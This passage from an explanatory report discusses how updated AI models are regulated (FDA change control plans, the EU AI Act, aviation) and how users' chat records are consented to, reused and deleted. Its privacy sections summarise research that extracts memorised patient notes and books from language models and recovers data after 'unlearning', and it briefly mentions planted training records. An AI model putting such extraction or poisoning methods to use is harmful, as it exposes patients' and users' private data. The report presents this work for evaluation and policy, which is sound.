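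| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and together | Staff may trust the alarm more, but it may miss some patients |

The description has to be specific enough that someone can test whether a later change fits it. "Improve the model with new data" would be too vague. FDA recommends a small number of changes, such as a measured improvement in accuracy, compatibility with another make of scanner, or better results for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The maker also has to say how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version.

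The protocol covers data collection, retraining, testing and release. The maker sets the pass mark in advance, for the same reason that the Argonne team named, before each trial, the cases that should improve. The maker compares each new version with both the last one and the original device, so small losses are less likely to build up unnoticed. If the new version fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, it records the failure and doesn't release the change. The maker may repeat a test if the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a damaged data file. This is reasonable, but it gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck.

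The impact assessment has to consider the changes in combination because changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm together, as the rewards in the GPT-4o update may have done. Suppose one change makes the monitor wait a few seconds longer before sounding an alarm, and another lets it work with a slower sensor. Each delay might be acceptable alone, but the combined delay could be too long.

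### An acceptable change and one that needs a new application

The FDA leaves the numbers in its scenario blank, so suppose the original monitor detects 90% of episodes of instability and the plan allows that rate to fall by at most 3 percentage points. In the test, the retrained model gives a third fewer false alarms and still detects 90% of episodes.

The size of the test affects whether the model passes. With 500 episodes, the margin of error is about 2.6 points, so the true detection rate is probably at least 87.4% and the model passes. With 200 episodes and the same measured result, the margin is about 4.2 points, so the true rate could be below 86% and the model fails. If the model passes, the maker updates the instructions, tells users about the change, and files the evidence in its own records. The maker doesn't need to submit a new application.

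In FDA's other scenario, the retrained model has the same detection rate and number of false alarms as before, but the maker notices that it can now predict instability before it begins. To advertise this, the maker needs a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Predictions are also harder to test than detections, since staff may treat the patient in time to prevent the instability, making it unclear whether the warning was right.

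A change that is in the plan can also need a new application if the maker can't test it as promised. In a scenario about software that recommends ventilator settings, the maker retrains the model for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer) from the one in the protocol. The authorisation therefore no longer covers the change.

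*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve was updated under a plan. The software helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to check that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

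### Automatic updates

FDA doesn't require AI models to stay fixed until a person changes them, though people often assume it does. The models on the market were once generally fixed. Citeline's *Califf Says US FDA’s Role In Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Development Is ‘Convener’*, an article from Robert Califf's time as FDA commissioner, reports that the hundreds of AI products then on sale had "closed algorithms", which couldn't change over time.

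But the guidance covers automatic updates as well as manual ones. The 2024 text defines automatic changes as those that software implements by itself, and also calls them "continuous learning". In a January 2025 webinar, transcribed in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA official said that the guidance generally applies to devices that learn continuously. According to Brown and Szewczyk, the August 2025 edition allows a plan to cover automatic updates.

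Live learning can be legal in a US medical device, but only within limits that FDA has authorised. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". The maker must say which changes will be automatic and how often they will happen, from once a year to continuously. The plan should also explain how the maker will monitor the device in use and when it will restore an earlier version. FDA suggests "guardrails" that limit how far automatic updates can go, and strongly encourages makers to discuss such plans with it before applying.

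Boundaries on what a device can change make it easier to test before it goes on sale. Suppose the patient monitor can adjust only its alarm threshold to suit each hospital, and only within a fixed range. The maker can then test thresholds across the whole range in advance. If the software can change all of the model's weights, the maker can't test every model that might result, so each new version would have to pass an automatic release gate before it was used on patients.

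Adapting the device separately in each hospital also makes monitoring harder. Two hundred hospitals could end up with 200 versions, each with too few patients to reveal a small decline in performance.

### Why test data must stay separate

FDA defines test data as data never used to train the model. It also says test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data, which is stricter than requiring only that no patient be in both the training and test sets.

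For example, a hospital may X-ray its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A model trained there can learn to recognise the portable machine's images instead of the disease. It would do well on new patients from the same hospital and badly at a hospital that uses the portable machine for everybody. Only a test with data from other hospitals would expose the problem.

When a device learns from use, it is harder to keep training and test data separate, because new records keep arriving and the same patients come back. The FDA therefore asks makers how they will protect the test data, both from the start of data collection and during retraining. It also asks how they will prevent anyone from maliciously adding or deleting records, the medical version of planted feedback.

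### How a test set wears out

A sealed test set becomes less reliable each time its results influence what developers do next, even if nobody looks at the cases. Suppose, as an extreme example, that a test has 400 yes-or-no questions and an engineer submits 100 models that answer at random. Their scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The engineer keeps the roughly half that scored above 50%, which average about 52%, and combines them into one model that gives the majority answer to each question.

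Each of the chosen models was slightly lucky on these 400 questions, and the vote adds up their luck, so the combined model scores about 61%. The engineer achieved this by seeing only the models' scores, not the questions or answers. On new questions, the combined model would still be right only half the time.

When developers keep the changes that raised the score and drop the rest, they are doing a milder version of submitting random models. The score then rises faster than the model improves.

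Telling developers only whether a version passed reveals much less. Suppose an update that should fail has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer keeps revising it and retesting on the same test set, the chance that at least one of the first ten attempts wrongly passes is at most 25%. The developer can bring this limit back down to 2.5% by requiring stronger evidence, so that each attempt has only a 0.25% chance of passing by luck. That requires a larger test, or more good updates will fail.

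The 2024 text in Innolitics' transcript has a single question about reusing test data, which is how makers who plan to do this will prevent bias from developers learning too much about the data and the results. It doesn't set a maximum number of uses. The lack of a limit matters most for automatic updates, because a device that tested a new version on the same set every week would use that set 52 times a year.

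The surest remedy is to replace the test cases regularly, as Cursor does with its benchmark. Another reason to do this in medicine is that patients, equipment and treatments change. But experts have to decide the right answer for each new case, and for a rare disease there may not be enough new patients. The maker also has to run both the original device and the latest version on the new cases, because scores on the old set aren't comparable with scores on the new one.

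### How many devices have a plan

Few makers have used this option. A study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

The other 751 devices may still change, because a plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new application. Makers can carry out smaller changes by documenting them. FDA's guidance was also a draft until December 2024, so many makers in the study had to decide before it was final. Even so, Dabek and colleagues consider the low number a possible "missed opportunity" and think that unidentified barriers are discouraging makers.

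One likely barrier is that adding a plan to a device already on sale requires a new application, as FDA officials told two makers of such devices who asked at the webinar. A maker with only one update in mind gains little from adding a plan, because it could use the same application to get the update itself authorised.

It isn't clear whether any of the 43 devices updates automatically, because the reported figures don't separate automatic from manual changes. Fibresolve doesn't update automatically, since its model stays locked between updates. There is a legal route for continuous learning, but no good evidence yet of how it works in practice.

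### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also allows high-risk systems to keep learning after they go on sale. Before then, a system must go through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. But changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

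This is close to FDA's approach, though less developed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give. A hospital software company might write that it will retrain its model every three months and never let the detection rate fall below 87%. The company can't tell from the Act whether it must also specify the data and the training method. The EU's separate rules for medical devices also have no direct equivalent of the Act's "substantial modification", so a company may have to judge the same update by two standards.

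Under Article 15, providers of systems that keep learning must also limit feedback loops from biased outputs. For a sepsis alert, such a loop could arise from retraining on the records of patients whose treatment the alert had changed. Limiting how much each update can change the model wouldn't be enough, because many small updates based on distorted records can add up.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, so they can check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. This applies to fixed models too, because they can become outdated.

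Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for high-risk systems were to take effect on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to no later than 2 December 2027 and the second to no later than 2 August 2028. A company planning an update should therefore check the Act's current text.

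### Frozen models in aviation

Aviation regulators have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's AI roadmap from the same year distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

Freezing a model makes the evidence for it much simpler, because every aircraft with a given software version runs exactly the model the engineers tested. If each aircraft learned from its own flights, two of the same type could respond differently to the same situation, and engineers would learn little about one by testing the other. After an accident, investigators would also have to recover the exact version that was running at the time.

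A manufacturer can still improve a frozen model through a controlled update, which means training a new version on flight records and getting it approved. But any fault in the old version remains in every aircraft until the new one is ready.

### Whether slow approval keeps faults in use

That disadvantage is also the main objection to approval rules in medicine. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements that would help patients.

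Delay can cause considerable harm. Suppose the original patient monitor misses 100 of the 1,000 episodes of instability that occur each month across the hospitals that use it, and an improved version would miss 70. If approval takes five months, the delay causes 150 additional missed episodes.

Releasing every update immediately can also cause harm, because some updates make performance worse. Suppose four in five updates bring that improvement, while the fifth makes the monitor miss 400 episodes a month. Waiting five months then adds an average of 120 missed episodes per update (0.8 × 150). Immediate release adds an average of 60 for each month that a bad update stays in use (0.2 × 300). Immediate release is therefore better only if the maker can detect and withdraw a bad update within two months. That may be too little time to detect a rare failure, or one that looks like the ordinary course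 of an illness.

FDA says makers don't have to choose between these two. In RAPS's *Experts*, a report from a professional society for regulatory specialists, FDA official Kathryn Drzewiecki says a plan can help makers improve their products without repeatedly submitting applications. The maker still has to test each update but no longer has to wait for a new review. In the example, testing would stop most of the bad updates, and patients would get the good ones months earlier.

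This works well for faults that the maker expected. If the plan already provides for retraining to reduce false alarms, the maker can start as soon as hospitals complain about them. It works less well for unexpected faults, because a maker can't describe a repair for a fault that nobody has imagined. Generative AI may produce more such faults, and FDA officials said at the webinar that the guidance applies to it but contains no specific recommendations for it.

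If an update causes an unexpected fault, going back to an earlier version may be the fastest response. If the fault was in the original device, going back will not fix it, and the maker may have to restrict the device's use or take it out of service until FDA has authorised a repair.

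## Consent, privacy and deletion of users' records

The FDA can authorise a maker to retrain its patient monitor, but that doesn't settle whether the maker may use patients' records to do it. Chatbot conversations raise the same question. Someone who corrects a chatbot about a medicine came for an answer, and a company that turns the conversation into a test case or training example is using it for a different purpose. If the person later objects, the company can quickly delete the test case, but it has no reliable way to remove one conversation from a trained model's weights.

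### What Anthropic asked its users

Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the company didn't train Claude on users' chats unless they opted in or submitted a chat as feedback, or a safety review flagged the chat. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 2025) announced that the company would ask all users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could use their chats and coding sessions to improve its models. Existing users saw the question in a pop-up and, after 8 October 2025, had to answer it to keep using Claude.

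If a user agrees, Anthropic may keep the chats for up to five years, in a form that doesn't identify the user. This covers new chats and any old ones that the user resumes. If the user refuses, the previous 30-day rule still applies. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. Anthropic can keep a flagged chat for up to two years under either choice, and can use it to train its safety models. It doesn't use "incognito" chats to improve Claude.

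Anthropic describes its new terms as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls them a move from opt-in to opt-out, because they allow training unless the user turns the setting off. Both descriptions are partly right. Users had to answer to keep using Claude, but if the setting is already on, a user who accepts the terms without reading them has agreed to training.

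The change didn't apply to Anthropic's services for companies, governments and schools, or to developers who connect their own software to Claude, including through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic therefore doesn't train by default on questions that a hospital's staff ask through Claude for Work, but it may train on the same questions if a nurse asks them from a personal account.

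According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the July 2026 edition still lets consumers control whether their conversations train models.

### OpenAI's defaults, and the exception for ratings

OpenAI uses a different default for personal accounts. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains that data sharing is on for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans until the user turns it off. The two companies' other rules are similar:

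| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Users must choose; the setting allows or stops training | Training allowed unless the user opts out |
| Incognito or temporary chats | Not used to improve models | Not used while they remain temporary |
| Chats that a user rates | Whole conversation may train models | Whole conversation may train models, even after an opt-out |
| Business accounts | Not used by default, but submitted feedback may be | Not used by default; the organisation can opt in |
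| Chats that a user deletes | Gone from storage within 30 days | Gone within 30 days, unless already separated from the account or needed for security or legal reasons |

When a user gives one answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI and Anthropic may use the entire conversation for training, which can surprise people who have refused it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says this applies even to users who have opted out. Someone who spends an hour discussing a divorce and then gives a thumbs-down to a badly formatted list may have sent in the whole discussion. The business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* makes the same exception for feedback, so an employee can share a conversation that the employer's contract would otherwise keep out of training.

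Anthropic separates feedback from the user's account before using it. This protects the user if somebody reads the record, but it can make the record hard to find if the user wants it deleted. A team that makes tests from feedback could replace each user's name with a random code and keep the list matching codes to names somewhere more secure. When a user asks for deletion, the team could then find the record and every test case made from it.

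Often, the person in a record never made a choice about how it would be used. If a shop builds its support assistant on OpenAI's models, its customers have no OpenAI setting to change. Under OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, the shop can opt in to sharing its traffic with OpenAI, and some organisations get up to 10 million free tokens a day on smaller models in return. The shop must confirm that it has the necessary permissions, so it has to tell customers what will happen to their messages.

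### What models reproduce from their training data

Deletion matters partly because training can leave traces of individual records in a model. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) measured these traces by training a model with about 9 billion weights on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of US family doctors. They then gave the model different amounts of information about a patient and asked it to write a clinical note.

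When prompted with public facts such as age, occupation and number of children, the model reproduced almost no text from the patient's real notes and revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. But when the prompt contained the details in a typical appointment reminder (the patient's name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and clinic), the model reproduced a passage of at least 30 tokens from that patient's notes in 95.9% of cases. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its output distinguished patients who had had an abortion from those who hadn't with a score of 0.91, and the score for HIV was 0.82.

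This was close to a worst case. The notes contained names, every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and doctors often copy text from one note to the next, which makes the text easier for a model to memorise. About 36% of the matching text was standard wording, such as a list of symptoms the patient didn't have. But models can also memorise some text with less training. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that models trained on records from 10,000 patients reproduced more than 3,000 pieces of protected health information.

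Commercial safeguards reduce the risk that a model will reveal its training data, but don't remove it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered varying amounts of copyrighted books from four models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. This doesn't show that anyone could recover a particular chat, because popular books probably appear many times in training data, whereas a chat usually appears once. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) is closer to the case of user feedback because it concerns further training with examples and rewards. It found that open models readily repeat data from this training, and that a search for near-identical wording would have missed at least nine tenths of the repeated data.

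Some apparent leaks of training data are false alarms. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a capable model can copy text from the prompt even if it never saw that text in training. A fair test therefore also includes similar text that the model never trained on. Ronaghi and colleagues did this with matched patients whose notes they had left out of the training data.

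### Removing a record from the weights

According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning off the model improvement setting keeps a user's stored chats out of future training runs, but the data stays in models already trained and in runs already under way.

The surest way to remove a record from a model is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for every request is too expensive with a large model. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods, which adjust a trained model's weights to stop it producing certain information. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested five of these methods in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They trained a model on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then tried to remove some of these details.

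The researchers recovered nearly 97% of the postcode characters after using a method that had seemed to remove them completely. The method made the correct answer very unlikely, so the model produced nonsense when asked for the postcodes, but the researchers could find the characters by picking the least likely letter or digit at each position. Another method taught the model to reply that it didn't know. By the researchers' measure, it hid 82% of the information about birth years, but only 3% once they restricted the output to possible years.

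The postcode test covered only five people. The recovery also needed direct access to the model's internal probabilities, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has but ordinary ChatGPT or Claude users don't. One of the five methods resisted simple recovery better, though a wider search still found traces of the data. In general, the settings that hid information best also did the most damage to the model's other abilities.

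*DurableUn* (2026) describes how compressing a model can also undo unlearning and bring back deleted data. Companies often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. Hu and colleagues found that compression alone recovered little of the private data they tested, so the risk seems to depend on the kind of information.

Retraining did work, since a copy that Hu and colleagues trained without the chosen details had nothing to recover. This was practical because they started from an existing model and repeated only the last, short stage of training. A company that trains on feedback could do the same by starting each new version from weights saved before the feedback stage, much as it would after finding planted ratings. Retraining is much harder if each update builds on the last, especially when updates are as frequent as Cursor's.

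### European rules on reuse and erasure

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal ground for each use of personal data, and training a model on a customer's conversation is a separate use from answering the customer's question. Consent is one possible ground, but users must give it actively. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box isn't enough. A company that trains on chats by default will usually rely on "legitimate interests" instead. To do so, it must have a lawful reason for the training, need the data for it, and show that the users' interests don't outweigh its own. Users can object to this use of their data. Training on health data requires a further justification, such as explicit consent.

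The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping it. The right covers a stored chat, and a test case if someone could still identify the person in it. It covers a model's weights only if they contain personal data.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in a December 2024 opinion that regulators can't assume a model is anonymous just because its developer says so. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of getting someone's personal data out of it, either directly or by asking it questions, must be insignificant, taking into account all the means people are reasonably likely to use. If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may order it to delete some of the data or, in some circumstances, the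 whole model.

The model that Ronaghi and colleagues trained would almost certainly fail this test, since an appointment reminder was enough to extract a patient's notes. It is less clear whether the unlearned models would fail, because ordinary questions produced nothing useful. A regulator could reasonably expect someone to try the recovery method if the weights are public, but the argument that the data is inaccessible is stronger if a company keeps the weights on its own servers.

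Two later rulings partly favoured organisations that use data. In May 2025, a higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis. The decision was preliminary and concerned public posts, so it offers only weak support for training on private chats. In September 2025, the EU's highest court held that data with names replaced by codes can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone.

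### Four ways to use a sensitive correction

Suppose a woman tells a pharmacy's chat assistant that she takes lithium for bipolar disorder, mentions her town and her doctor, and a few messages later asks whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. The assistant says yes. A pharmacist steps in and explains that ibuprofen can raise lithium to a dangerous level. The exchange would make a good test case, but the record reveals her psychiatric diagnosis.

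The pharmacy could ask her permission to keep her exact words, including the gap between her mention of lithium and her question, which may have caused the mistake. The request should separate testing from training, because she can effectively withdraw consent only for testing. Her consent doesn't cover the doctor she named, so the pharmacy should still remove that name. If she later withdraws consent, the team loses the case and has to recalculate old scores without it before comparing them with new ones.

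The second option is to remove identifying details. Software can do the first pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text* describes a free program that finds eight kinds of personal data, including names and addresses, and runs on the user's own computer. It works less well in languages other than English and doesn't guarantee anonymity, so OpenAI recommends human review for sensitive material. Removing every name wouldn't be enough. If one person in 500 takes lithium, a town of 5,000 has about ten such people, and the user's age might narrow that to one. The editor should remove the town, which doesn't affect the answer, and keep the lithium, which does. Whether to keep her age is a harder decision, because it can affect which painkiller is safe. Removing identifying details keeps the test realistic only if they don't determine the right answer.

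A pharmacist could instead write an artificial case about an invented patient who takes lithium and wants ibuprofen. Hu and colleagues similarly invented their 400 people, partly because privacy law prevented them from publishing real data. The pharmacy could share the artificial case with its software supplier with little risk, as long as it doesn't follow the original too closely. But invented questions tend to be too tidy. If the writer puts both drugs in the same sentence, the assistant may answer correctly because the question has become easier. The pharmacy can check for this by running both cases on the faulty version of the assistant before deleting the original. If the assistant fails the real conversation in eight of ten runs and the artificial one in only one, the writer needs to restore whatever made the original difficult.

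Finally, the pharmacy could keep the real conversation in its own system, run each new version of the assistant on it there, and tell the supplier only whether that version passed. This preserves the full conversation, but the supplier's engineers can't read it to find out why the assistant failed. The pharmacy still needs a legal ground for keeping the conversation. It must also make sure that the model runs on the pharmacy's own servers or that the model's provider doesn't store the test messages.

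The last condition became harder to meet in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, from 9 June the company required everything that customers sent to its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, even for organisations whose data it normally agreed not to store. Its reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced an alternative in which the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until this alternative was ready, the company allowed eligible customers to go without storage. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in November. It is meant for detecting misuse, not running tests, but it shows that a supplier can check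 sensitive records without holding them.

In the lithium case, the pharmacy would probably do best to ask to keep the original for a few weeks, use it to check an artificial version, and then delete it. The artificial version can stay in the regression tests for years.

### The users who refuse

Consent also changes which problems a team sees. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are about health. Users let the team use half of the other conversations, but only one in ten of those about health. The team then has 4,500 other conversations and 100 about health, so health makes up about 2% of its data instead of 10%. A benchmark of 200 cases drawn at random from this data would have about four health questions instead of 20. An assistant that got half of all health questions wrong and everything else right would lose about one percentage point on this benchmark instead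 of five.

The team could count each health case five times to restore the right proportion, but that corrects the total only if the 100 people who agreed had the same kinds of problems as the 900 who refused. They may well not have, since someone willing to share a question about hay fever may refuse to share one about an abortion.

Excluding business customers' data has a similar effect on AI companies. If hospitals and law firms keep their data out of training, a company will learn about medicine and law mostly from people asking at home, whose questions differ from those of doctors and lawyers. Experts can fill some of these gaps by writing artificial cases, but without real conversations for comparison, they can't check whether their cases leave out what makes the real ones hard.
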